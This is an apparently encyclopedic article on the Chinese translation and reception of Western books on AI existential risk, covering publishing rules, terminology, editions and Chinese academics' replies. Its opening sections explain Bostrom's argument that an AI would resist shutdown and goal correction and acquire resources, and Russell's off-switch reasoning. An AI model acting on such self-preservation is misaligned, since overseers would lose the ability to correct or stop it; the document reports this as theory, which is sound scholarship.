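# Western books and ideas on AI risk in China: translation and reception

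## What the books argue and how a foreign idea reaches Chinese readers

Western writers have long argued that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity, and the argument reached mainland China mostly through translated books. Since 2015, Chinese publishers have issued most of the well-known ones, including Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Since 2023, Chinese versions of newer essays have often appeared online within days of the English. Philosophers, computer scientists, officials and ordinary readers in China have responded in very different ways, and observers still disagree about whether the argument found an audience there or was seen as Western alarmism.

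The central term is *existential risk*. Bostrom, a philosopher who worked at Oxford, introduced it in 2002. The Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry quotes his definition of it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition covers extinction as well as outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent global tyranny.

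### The argument in four steps

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, reports Bostrom's cautious forecast of a sizeable chance of human-level machines by mid-century, with superintelligence perhaps fairly soon afterwards. Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as the effort that goes into making a system smarter ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of doing so ("recalcitrance"). Once a system can do AI research itself, its own work adds to that effort, and progress accelerates unless the difficulty rises just as fast.

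This is the most disputed step, and Brundage lists three dissenters. The economist Robin Hanson holds that "intelligence" names many separate skills, so no single project could improve them all and get ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher on AI forecasting, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between spending on a technology and its later rate of progress. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, suspected in 2015 that growing complexity might stall AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California points out that Bengio later signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction.

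Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal; a mind as able as Einstein's could want only to count blades of grass. A more intelligent machine therefore won't necessarily pursue what its makers intended. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, imagined a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" that might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

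An AI system will resist correction because, whatever its goal, it will achieve more of it if it keeps running and nobody changes that goal. Bostrom uses the term *instrumental goals* for goals that help a system achieve its main one, and he expects very different systems to converge on the same few: preserving themselves, keeping their goals intact, improving their own thinking, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Even a machine whose only goal is to count grass would then treat a person reaching for the off switch as an obstacle.

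A mistake in building advanced AI could be irreversible. Engineers usually learn from failures and repair them, but they would get no second attempt with a system that outmatches them and blocks repair. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the situation to a chess match between humanity and a machine with opposed aims, and says "we wouldn't win that chess match", as quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* page.

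None of these steps requires AI to be conscious or to hate people. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Some critics reject the first premise because they expect the technology to stall, while others accept it but deny that powerful AI would destroy humanity.

General readers get most Western arguments about AI risk from three books. *Superintelligence* gave them the ideas of orthogonality and instrumental goals. In it, Bostrom also argues that intuitive safeguards, such as confining a machine to answering questions, are less safe than they look.

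In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark surveyed possible futures, from comfortable coexistence with machines to human extinction, and asked readers which they would want. Readers can consider that question without accepting Bostrom's forecast.

Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines should serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine estimates its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead regardless is worth +2 on average. Letting a well-informed owner veto the plan is worth +6, because the owner would block it if it were harmful, so the machine has its own reason to leave the off switch alone.

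### How a foreign book gets a Chinese edition

A Chinese edition begins with a sale of rights. According to *Copyright Trade after China Joined the Berne Convention*, Chinese or foreign copyright agencies negotiate most of these deals, and some big Chinese publishers buy directly from overseas publishers. China buys far more rights than it sells. Its publishers acquired 16,115 foreign titles in 2012, according to *Pro-active Guide for Foreign Scribes* (Humes, 2015).

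Only a licensed publisher may then publish the book. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the governing regulation in 2001 and revised it for the sixth time in December 2024. Sabio (2024) provides an English text in *Administrative Regulation on Publishing (Revised in 2024)*. The central publishing authority plans how many publishers the country should have. A new publisher needs a recognised sponsor, approval from the provincial and then the central authorities, and a permit. Each publisher submits its annual publishing plan to the provincial authorities for approval. "Major topics", those involving national security, social stability and the like, also need approval, and a publisher may not release a book on such a topic until it has completed the required filing.

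The licensed house also supplies the ISBN, which the Chinese trade calls the book number. Private companies drive much of the commercial activity but cannot obtain ISBNs on their own, so they work with a state house, which puts its name and number on the book. Luc Kwanten, who ran the rights agency Big Apple Tuttle-Mori, described these firms to Publishing Trends' *Publishing in China* (2009) as "publishers in all but name". The arrangement comes close to breaking the law, since the regulation forbids a publisher to sell or transfer its name or its book numbers. In the mid-2000s a Chinese official conceded that the numbers had still become commodities and that some houses lived on selling them. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), which reported his remarks, added that the government had imprisoned publishers for "fraudulent" use of numbers.

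Publishers are responsible for the content of their books, so the first person to censor a translation is normally an editor at the publishing house. Article 25 of the regulation bars, among other things, content that harms national unity, security or honour, disrupts social order, or spreads superstition. It does not mention artificial intelligence or human extinction. An editor handling a book on superintelligence would probably worry less about its thesis than about its examples, such as a passage on Chinese surveillance or a war over Taiwan. But clauses as broad as "social stability" are open to interpretation, so much depends on how cautious the editor is.

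Foreign authors may never learn that their books were changed in translation. PEN America's *Censorship and Conscience* (2015) reports that many authors sign contracts promising an intact text, then leave the translation to the Chinese publisher and never have it checked. A co-author of *The Great Wall and the Empty Fortress* told ChinaFile's *Censorship and Publishing in China* forum that his Chinese publisher signed a promise in 1997 to make no cuts, but dropped a whole chapter. He found out when his copy arrived. Publishers who sign PEN America's *Publishers’ Pledge on Chinese Censorship of Translated Works* agree to assess the risk of censorship beforehand and warn the author. These cases mostly concern politics and history, and they do not show that anyone cut the books on AI. But even when a contract forbids cuts, confirming that a translation is complete requires comparing it with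 the original.

### Where the discussion takes place

Articles and videos don't need a book number, which is one reason they spread faster. WeChat, the messaging app most Chinese adults use, hosts *official accounts* (公众号), channels that users subscribe to and where much Chinese technology journalism appears. Zhihu is a question-and-answer site whose users write long, often expert answers. Bilibili is a video site popular with students, where viewers' comments scroll across the picture. Douban is a site for rating and reviewing books and films. The Paper (澎湃新闻) is a state-owned news site in Shanghai that also runs essays and interviews with academics.

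Chinese AI researchers, especially younger ones, follow the English-language debate directly on X and other foreign platforms, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* stresses. Translations are therefore at most a convenience for them.

### Four words that do not map neatly

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Specialists writing in English usually separate the two, using "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour and "security" for deliberate attack. A 2025 national standard on generative AI has the official English title "Basic security requirements". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "safety" instead, explaining in a note to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) that the standard mainly covers accidents and unforeseen problems. Jeffrey Ding, who translates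 Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, uses "safety/security".

*Anquan* also covers the security of the political order. Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project (2025), examined standards from the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. They list 31 main *anquan* risks for developers to guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Colville used the standards to challenge Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who had seen a surprising consensus with Western developers on catastrophic risk in a December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese AI companies. Ten of the 17 had helped to draft the standards. Colville has a point about the word, but its breadth doesn't settle whether the companies share Western developers' concerns, because a signatory may care about both runaway machines and forbidden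 opinions. The specific hazards named in Chinese documents are better evidence. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) cites the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding document that Chinese standards bodies released in September 2025. The framework covers hazards such as weapons knowledge and loss of human control, and includes "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

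"Existential risk" has no settled Chinese translation. Gittings (2025) reports in *Existential Risk* that the usual one is 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*, "survival risk"), which appears mostly in translations and summaries of foreign research. Other writers prefer 生存性风险, whose extra syllable marks a type of risk, or 存在风险 (*cunzai fengxian*), from the word for "existence".

In the sentence "Advanced AI poses an existential risk", both *shengcun fengxian* and *cunzai fengxian* are imperfect translations of "existential risk". *Shengcun fengxian* means a risk to survival, but it can also describe a company close to bankruptcy, so the translator has to add whose survival is at stake. It also tends to lose Bostrom's other case, in which humanity survives but its prospects are gone. *Cunzai fengxian* is ambiguous because *cunzai* is also an ordinary verb meaning "there is". 先进人工智能存在风险 therefore reads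 most naturally as "advanced AI carries risks", a claim hardly anyone would dispute. To restore the alarming sense, the translator needs another verb, such as 构成 ("constitutes"), and preferably a gloss.

Meanings also shift in translation from Chinese into English. In a 2023 document on global governance, the State Council's official translators called the survival of civilization "an existential issue that must be squarely faced". Gittings notes that the Chinese adjective is *xianshi* (现实), which means "actual" or "realistic". An English reader could easily think "existential" was borrowed from Bostrom's vocabulary. It was not, although the sentence is about whether civilization can survive.

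The English term is not settled either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves opens her survey of possible definitions by saying that the notion is "not completely clear" (Greaves, 2023). In Chinese policy writing, the term can also look like a rival's slogan. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that defining AI risk has itself become a field of international competition, in which states and companies promote the accounts that suit them (Dong, 2025). The text on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) describes "existential risks" as the American emphasis.

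*Duiqi* (对齐), for "alignment", is the easiest of the four. It means to line things up, as a word processor lines up text, and it also works well for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Policy writers often use the longer 价值对齐, "value alignment"; a report from a government-linked institute, which ChinAI translated, lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models. The longer form raises the question of whose values the system should follow. The regulator's list begins with core socialist values, so a company that trains its chatbot to avoid a political topic could fairly call that alignment too.

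*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", is an everyday word for a skidding car or an unruly crowd, and the usual term in official texts. It had no established definition for AI in Chinese, according to the legal scholar Li Qiang, who wrote Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). He proposes that it mean an AI system fails to run according to the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The glossary project grew out of talks between Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the two sides exchanged 20 AI-risk terms at their February 2025 meeting in Munich and each defined nine of them.

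Li's examples show that *shikong* covers very different cases. Framework 2.0 applies the word to terrorists who learn from a chatbot how to make chemical weapons, though no machine disobeys anyone in that case. Elsewhere it describes a hypothetical system that suddenly becomes more capable, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. This is much closer to Bostrom's argument, although his does not require self-awareness. Context often shows which sense a speaker means. The Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan told an interviewer, in a conversation published by Pekingnology, that losing control was the most concerning kind of AI risk. He had already put malicious use in a separate category, so he presumably meant losing control of the machines themselves.

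### Four meanings of "reception"

People who ask how China received these ideas may want to know whether the ideas are available there, who reads about them, who agrees with them, or what they have influenced. Evidence on one of these questions is often poor evidence on another.

Availability means that a mainland reader can lawfully get the text in Chinese, which a book number proves. Readership means that people read it. The evidence for readership is sales, Douban ratings and view counts, which are all skewed because only some readers rate a book and a view may last a minute. None of these figures include the researchers who read the text in English.

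Agreement means that readers accept the argument or part of it. It matters which part they accept, because someone may be sure that machines will surpass people but think it absurd that the machines would resist being switched off. It also matters who the reader is. Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *China x AI Reference list* against any claim that "China does X", since even the party-state is a collection of bodies and people with their own aims.

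Influence is the hardest to establish. It means that someone does something they would not otherwise have done, as when a student changes field, a laboratory adds a test or an official drafts a clause. The "circuit breakers" in Framework 2.0 look like a response to Bostrom's machine that resists correction, but the drafters could have taken the idea from industrial safety or from their own long-standing wish to control technology. Connecting the clause to the books would take more than a resemblance, such as a citation or a participant's account.

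## The Chinese editions, 2015 to 2026

Chinese editions of the Western books on AI risk usually came out the year after the English original. It is easy to establish that these editions were available, but hard to tell how widely they were read, because no sales figures or dated copies of Douban scores have been found for *Superintelligence*, *Life 3.0* or *Human Compatible*.

### Before the books

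Some Chinese texts on catastrophic AI are probably older than any of the books. MIRI's website has a Chinese translation of a paper that its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, drafted in 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume co-edited by Bostrom. The title page doesn't list a translator. It uses the name Singularity Institute, which MIRI dropped in 2013, so the translation may date from before then, although a later translator could have copied an old heading.

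*人工智能作为全球风险中的积极和负面因素* (Yudkowsky, 2006) opens with the danger of overconfidence. Yudkowsky argues that hardly anyone would knowingly press a button that causes a global catastrophe, so the worry is someone who is sure the button does something else. He thinks people are prone to this mistake with AI because they easily overestimate how well they understand it. He also warns readers that almost no technical literature on the subject exists and that the analysis is his own.

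Another early effort was only partly translated. A website about the "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that Bostrom also describes, has a Chinese section with a bibliography, *参考书目* (2013). Below the Chinese title is a stock apology, in clumsy Chinese, that the content is "only applicable to English". The long list that follows is of English works, including Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, so Chinese readers needed English to go further.

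### Ten mainland editions

| Original | Chinese title | Publisher and year | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | 超级智能 | CITIC, 2015 | Zhang Tiwei and Zhang Yuqing |
| Shanahan, *The Technological Singularity* (2015) | 技术奇点 | CITIC, 2016 | — |
| Barrat, *Our Final Invention* (2013) | 我们最后的发明 | Publishing House of Electronics Industry, 2016 | — |
| Harari, *Homo Deus* (2016) | 未来简史 | CITIC, 2017 | Lin Junhong |
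| Tegmark, *Life 3.0* (2017) | 生命3.0 | Cheers (湛庐) with Zhejiang Education Press, 2018 | Wang Jieshu |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* (2019) | AI新生 | CITIC, September 2020 | Zhang Yi |
| Ord, *The Precipice* (2020) | 危崖 | CITIC, 2021 | — |
| Christian, *The Alignment Problem* (2020) | 人机对齐 | Hunan Science and Technology Press, 2023 | — |
| Suleyman, *The Coming Wave* (2023) | 浪潮将至 | CITIC, 2024 | — |
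| Harari, *Nexus* (2024) | 智人之上 | CITIC, 2024 | Lin Junhong |

A dash marks a translator whose name is unconfirmed. Catalogue records at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where the historian Yuval Noah Harari teaches, confirm the publisher and year of his *未来简史* (2017) and of the Chinese edition of his *Nexus* (2024). *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time* (Yang, 2016), an article in the English-language state newspaper China Daily, reported the Shanahan edition. The evidence for the Barrat, Ord, Christian and Suleyman editions and for the translators' names is weaker, and anyone citing those details should check the copyright page first. A Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), about what people would live for once technology had solved their practical problems, is also unconfirmed.

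Seven of the ten Chinese editions came out in the calendar year after the original, and *Nexus* came out in the same year. The other two took three years each. *Our Final Invention*, by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, was published in 2013 and reached China in 2016, just after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) appeared in Chinese in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT was released. Publishers seem more likely to have passed over these books until AI was in the news than to have resisted the subject.

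CITIC Press, a large commercial publisher owned by the state conglomerate CITIC Group, issued seven of the ten books. As a state-owned publisher, it would have had access to the necessary book numbers and approvals. Cheers, which published Life 3.0, is a private company, so it worked with a licensed publisher in Zhejiang.

CITIC sold foreign non-fiction of this kind as useful knowledge for ambitious readers. In its launch announcement, *智识的生活*, CITIC's imprint Xinsi (新思文化) promised books that would help readers understand and adapt to a fast-changing world. The announcement introduced the 2016 list with the slogan "the future has already arrived", though the list included John Keegan on war and Tom Holland on Rome. Those books are not about AI, but they show the kind of non-fiction CITIC was publishing. A reader of such books could buy Bostrom out of general curiosity about the future, without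 any prior interest in human extinction.

The ten books also differ in how much they focus on extinction. Barrat and Bostrom argue directly that AI could cause it. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, treats AI as one of several threats, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, worries as much about people misusing AI and synthetic biology as about machines escaping control. Harari's books are histories that also look far into the future. In *Homo Deus* he is more concerned that algorithms will make most people economically useless than that they will kill them. He is by far the best-known of these authors in China, so counting his readers as an audience for Bostrom's argument would greatly overstate the size of that audience.

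### What happened to the titles

The Chinese edition of *Superintelligence* closely translates Bostrom's subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies", as 路线图、危险性与应对策略 ("road map, dangers and coping strategies"). The other two core books sound more hopeful in Chinese than in English.

The subtitle of Tegmark's *Life 3.0* is "Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence". A Chinese reviewer who had evidently read the book when it came out in 2017 translated this literally, as 在人工智能的时代生而为人, on Douban's page for the English paperback (Tegmark 2018). The Chinese publisher used 人工智能时代 人类的进化与重生, "the evolution and rebirth of humanity in the age of AI". Tegmark does not promise evolution or rebirth, and humans die out in some of the futures he describes.

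The Chinese edition of Russell's book drops his subtitle, "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control". Its title, *AI新生*, means something like "AI: new life", and its subtitle, 破解人机共存密码——人类最后一个大问题, means "Cracking the code of human-machine coexistence: humanity's last big question". Coexistence is a fair description of what Russell hopes for, but readers could not tell from the cover that his worry is about keeping control.

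The publishers seem to have chosen the milder titles because they thought "rebirth" would sell better than "control", rather than out of caution. In 2016 a state publisher released Barrat's book with the subtitle 人工智能与人类时代的终结, an exact translation of "Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era". Ord's Chinese subtitle also keeps "existential risk", as 生存性风险.

The Chinese edition of *Human Compatible* has the same title, "AI新生", as the Japanese edition, which Misuzu Shobo published in 2021. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021) lists the Japanese edition along with Turkish, Korean and Ukrainian versions but omits the Chinese one, which was then a year old. A reader could easily mistake the "AI新生" on that list for the Chinese book.

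Bostrom's surname is written 博斯特罗姆 in the translation on MIRI's site, 波斯特洛姆 on the CITIC edition, and 伯斯特隆姆 in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Searching for only one spelling will therefore undercount Chinese interest in him.

### Endorsements and press

*Superintelligence* came to China with recommendations from businessmen whom Chinese readers already admired. Elon Musk had made headlines in August 2014 by agreeing with Bostrom that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence*, Bill Gates said in a March 2015 interview with Robin Li that he would "highly recommend" the book. Li was the head of Baidu, a Chinese search company and one of the country's leading AI companies. The Chinese edition came out that same year. It is unclear whether Li read the book.

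Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, came to Beijing in 2016, and his interview with China Daily is a fair example of how the press handled these books. The reporter, Yang, began with the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that machine intelligence would exceed human intelligence by 2045, and then introduced Shanahan as more careful. Shanahan would not give a date for the singularity, which he defines as human-level AI quickly followed by something far more capable. In Yang's summary, it "may or may not come". Yang mentioned "possible threats" once, as a reason to think about the morality of building such machines, and then turned to the film *Ex Machina*, whose director had come across an earlier book by Shanahan. The article does not discuss loss of control or extinction.

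Bi Yiling, CITIC's editor for the book, recommended it to the paper's readers as an easy-to-follow explanation, in simple language, of a fashionable subject. Yang explained the timing by saying that people in the Chinese technology industry were hotly discussing these ideas.

Chinese readers could already buy Tegmark's book on parallel universes, in a 2017 translation by Wang Jieshu, who also translated *Life 3.0*. The library record for the earlier book, *穿越平行宇宙* (泰格马克, 2017), promotes parallel universes as a theme that science-fiction films such as *Doctor Strange* had rushed to borrow. Readers who went on to *Life 3.0* would have met AI risk as another exciting idea from an adventurous physicist. That may have attracted readers to the book, though perhaps without making them feel personally threatened by what it described.

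Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, worked on the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*. Within weeks of its publication, they announced it in English and directed readers to the first chapter online. *Superintelligence* and *Life 3.0* may have had similar help, but no record of it has surfaced.

### What readers wrote

The few available reader comments show no pattern. On the Douban page for the English *Life 3.0*, one person wrote in April 2019 that after three weeks the only things left were the definitions of Life 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 and "some wild dreams". The book opens with those definitions. Bacteria (1.0) can redesign neither their bodies nor their behaviour within a lifetime; people (2.0) can learn new behaviour; a future form of life (3.0) could redesign its body as well. So this reader remembered the classification but not the argument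 about risk. A longer review on the same page calls the book a systematic rethinking of life, intelligence and how people should get along with AI. Both reviewers treated it as a book about the future in general.

In 2025, a Hong Kong librarian recommended *超智慧*, the Taiwanese translation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, on a government reading site and was struck by the danger it describes. The librarian admitted never having thought seriously about superintelligence before, having assumed it was at least decades away. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that matched the best American ones, and the librarian began to wonder whether superintelligence might arrive within a few years. The recommendation also discusses Bostrom's control problem and praises the book's summary tables and lists. This is only one person, outside the mainland, but the book's question came to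 feel urgent to them after a Chinese company's release, more than ten years after the book came out in English.

The Taiwanese edition translates "superintelligence" as 超智慧 rather than the mainland's 超级智能, because Taiwan uses 智慧, which means "wisdom" on the mainland, for machine intelligence. The Taiwanese bookseller Tenlong gives the edition's full title on its page for the English paperback of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2016): 超智慧:AI風險的最佳解答, "Superintelligence: the best answer to AI risk". This is probably the least faithful of the Chinese titles, since Bostrom spends much of the book explaining why the obvious answers fail. Taiwan is not subject to mainland censorship, which is another reason to hesitate before attributing an optimistic subtitle to censors.

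### Did anyone cut the texts?

No cuts to the three core books are known, but some may have gone unnoticed. PEN America and ChinaFile collected cases in which authors took a long time to notice cuts, and nobody seems to have compared these editions with the originals line by line. A comparison could sensibly start with *Life 3.0*, where one of the futures Tegmark describes, called "1984", is a surveillance state whose human rulers ban research that could lead to superintelligence. A mainland editor might have trimmed that passage, or left it alone because it names no country.

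The catalogue record for *Nexus* lists 230 pages for the Chinese edition and 492 for the American one. The difference probably has a more ordinary explanation than censorship, although Harari does write in the book about surveillance and how totalitarian governments handle information. A Chinese text takes up fewer pages than the same text in English, formats differ, and cataloguers make mistakes; the same catalogue lists 406 pages for the Chinese *Homo Deus*, from the same publisher. The page counts alone can't show whether anything was cut, but a comparison of the chapters would.

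### Is a bad translation worse than none?

In the autumn of 2020, a user of LessWrong, a forum where much of the Western argument about AI risk took shape, asked why nobody had translated Russell's *Human Compatible* into Chinese. China was investing heavily in AI, so it seemed important to the user that people there could read the book. The user wondered whether the influential people in China all read English anyway and, if not, what was preventing a translation and what could be done about it.

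The person from Russell's centre replied that CITIC had published the translation the month before.

By then others had taken the question seriously and offered practical advice. One pointed out that a translation normally happens when a local publisher buys the rights, expecting to make money, so the first step was to ask the original publisher whether talks were under way. A promise to buy a thousand copies and give them away might help to persuade a hesitant publisher. The advice was reasonable, but it shows how little some of the people most worried about Chinese AI knew about what Chinese readers could already buy, five years after *Superintelligence*.

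Another participant replied that the ideas of effective altruism were difficult to translate well into Chinese and that bad translations carried substantial risks. The participant had spoken to someone in Hong Kong who followed attempts to bring the movement's ideas into Chinese. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many regard AI as a leading threat to humanity. An essay linked in the discussion similarly argued that the movement's ideas, like those of AI safety, are unusual and hard to convey in brief or simplified form.

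The worry is that translating a new idea too soon could leave it worse off than not translating it at all. The first translator has to choose new words for it, and if those words are poor, or make the idea sound like science fiction or foreign propaganda, readers form an opinion that a better translation must later overcome. Early enthusiasts also become the idea's local representatives, whether or not they understand it. On this view, it would be wiser to wait for people who know both the subject and the culture, and meanwhile to talk to interested Chinese researchers in person.

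The Chinese version of Yudkowsky's paper is poorly translated in places. The original opens "By far the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence", but the translator wrote 迄今为止, which means "so far". A few lines later, Yudkowsky remarks that building a star out of hydrogen is hard too, and the translator rendered "star" as 星球, which most readers would take to mean a planet. The title also sounds off because it pairs 积极 ("positive") with 负面 ("negative"), each of which normally has a different opposite. Readers can still follow the argument despite these errors.

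It is harder to find evidence that such errors last. Later translators do not seem to have felt bound by earlier ones. They spelled Bostrom's name afresh each time, and Taiwan coined its own word for superintelligence although the mainland already had one. "Existential risk" still has several Chinese translations, whereas a strong first-translation effect would have left only one. The translator of Ord's subtitle chose the version that most clearly conveys the kind of risk, even though less careful versions had had nearly two decades to take hold. A bad first impression may last longer than a poorly chosen term, but nobody has measured this.

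One argument against delaying translations to perfect their vocabulary is that an effective altruist in Hong Kong or California could hold back a volunteer translation but had no say over CITIC, which bought books when it expected them to sell. Readers would also have met the idea anyway through *Ex Machina*, Kurzweil's 2045 and newspaper summaries, none of which was more accurate than a competent translation of Bostrom. Chinese philosophers were already discussing it too. Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was writing about superintelligence before *Human Compatible* existed in any language. And if advanced AI might come soon, each year of delay would leave officials and students who don't read English without the argument, though researchers who do would lose little.

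One contributor to the LessWrong discussion objected to the whole project, arguing that China's leaders cared about making AI more capable and that a book would not change that. The best reply was that the book might change what they counted as capable. Nobody wants a bridge that may collapse, and an army that learned its new machine might attack it would see the machine as a threat. The argument gives even a selfish government a reason to care, because no government gains from a machine that its overseers can't direct.

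The reply works only if readers accept that the machine would be hard to control. Someone who thinks control is an ordinary engineering problem will agree about the bridge and keep building the machine. Those readers need a translation that includes Russell's reasons as well as his conclusion. The effective altruists had a point about fidelity here, because a summary that says "AI could be dangerous" gives an engineer no argument to assess. But this supports translating whole books well and gives little support to waiting. By the time the forum discussed waiting, the whole book was already on sale.

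### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore stop its development. The book was on the New York Times best-seller list within three weeks. No mainland or Taiwanese edition was found as of early October 2026.

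The lack of a Chinese edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't show much yet. The English original is almost thirteen months old. *Human Compatible* had a Chinese edition after about eleven months, but *The Alignment Problem* took three years, and a publisher may already hold the rights without having announced it. If the delay continues, the book's content may be a reason. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on advanced AI, enforced if necessary by military strikes on data centres that break it. A mainland editor could reasonably wonder whether a passage on bombing another country's computers touches national security and so must be filed as a "major topic". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* raised no such question. Taiwan has no such filing rule, so a Taiwanese edition without a mainland one would make this explanation more plausible. Neither has appeared so far, which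 could equally be because publishers are slow or uninterested.

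## Replies from Chinese philosophers and scientists, 2015 to 2022

Chinese academics were arguing about superintelligence in print within a year of Bostrom's book. By 2018 their replies ranged from flat dismissal to proposals for controlling a superintelligent machine. Many depended on whether a machine has to be conscious before it can be dangerous, a question Bostrom had tried to leave out of his argument.

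### AlphaGo, Hawking and the "AI threat theory"

The physicist Stephen Hawking, whom Chinese journalists nicknamed "King of the Universe", said on American television in June 2014 that AI might become a real danger in the not too distant future. Eight days later Science and Technology Daily (2014), a state newspaper, reported the warning in *机器人“进化”卡在哪?* ("Where is the 'evolution' of robots stuck?"). Bostrom's book had not yet come out in English. Later that year Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* recounts.

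In February 2015 a translated American blog post about superintelligence spread widely on WeChat. Its author, Tim Urban, compared the arrival of a superintelligence to an all-powerful god landing on Earth, and asked whether the god would be kind. The computer scientist William Wang, then at Carnegie Mellon University, replied that June in *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory"). Wang (2015) complained that a politics graduate had mixed speculation with hand-drawn charts without real data, and asked whether the theory was science or junk. He said the post rested on Ray Kurzweil's ideas about the singularity. But Urban had taken much of his second instalment from Bostrom, whose reasoning about a machine's goals doesn't depend on Kurzweil's dates, so Wang's complaints about the charts leave that reasoning unanswered.

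The Go program AlphaGo drew much more attention to the subject by beating Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie, China's best player, 3–0 in May 2017. That July the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao held a public discussion for more than 300 people and printed it as *人工智能:边原创冲刺边伦理“刹车”* ("AI: sprinting for originality while applying the ethical brake"). Yu Hai, a sociologist at Fudan University, said that Ke's defeat had made many people worry about human dignity, and compared it with the earlier blows dealt by Copernicus, Marx and Freud. Wei Hui, a Fudan computer scientist and the event's main speaker, thought AlphaGo had modest academic value and great commercial value. He said that Chinese companies had recognised its importance only after it succeeded, and had then rushed to set up AI departments.

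The Chinese press called such fears, voiced by Musk, Hawking and others, 人工智能威胁论 ("AI threat theory"). The phrase can suggest exaggeration or even bad faith because it follows the pattern of "China threat theory" (中国威胁论), the usual Chinese name for foreign claims that China's rise endangers other countries.

Warnings about AI covered several different claims. In *人工智能是否会威胁人类,现两极观点* ("Will AI threaten humanity? Opinion is polarised"), Zhu Yehua (2017) surveyed the dispute for the journal Science & Technology Review. She reported Musk's statement that AI was the greatest threat to human civilisation, Hawking's prediction that automation would reach middle-class jobs, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee's fear that AI would unbalance the world economy and shift power between countries. Lee nevertheless regarded AI as a tool.

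Most of the Chinese scientists she quoted responded to the claim about jobs. Wang Feiyue of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that workers would change roles, because people would still have to monitor and direct the machines. His colleague Yi Jianqiang expected work to take new forms. They may be right, but neither remark is about whether people could stop a machine more capable than themselves. Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, came closer to addressing Musk's claim. He pointed out that AlphaGo had learned from tens of millions of games and worked in one narrow field, so its victory was no evidence that machines would soon overtake human intelligence. His argument was about timing, and Bostrom had expected human-level machines only around mid-century.

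### Machines as tools or as descendants

Zhai Zhenming, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, and Peng Xiaoyun, a doctoral student there, rejected Bostrom's argument outright in *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How will 'strong AI' change the world?", 2016). The paper cites the CITIC translation of *Superintelligence* six times, by Kindle location, with every citation in the first half of the book. It also cites Kurzweil in Chinese, and Hawking and Stuart Russell in English. The CITIC edition was therefore in scholarly use within about a year of publication.

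Their argument depends on a sharp division between weak and strong AI. Weak AI includes AlphaGo and every other machine that does not use quantum mechanics, which Zhai and Peng believe is needed to explain consciousness. Such a machine might pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. It would still lack intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about something) and qualia (what experiences feel like from the inside). It is a tool, and it can get out of control only in the way an aircraft, a dam or a nuclear plant can. Zhai and Peng worry instead that a few people will control the technology and use it to damage everyone else's freedom and dignity. They propose developing it in the open, with philosophers and artists involved.

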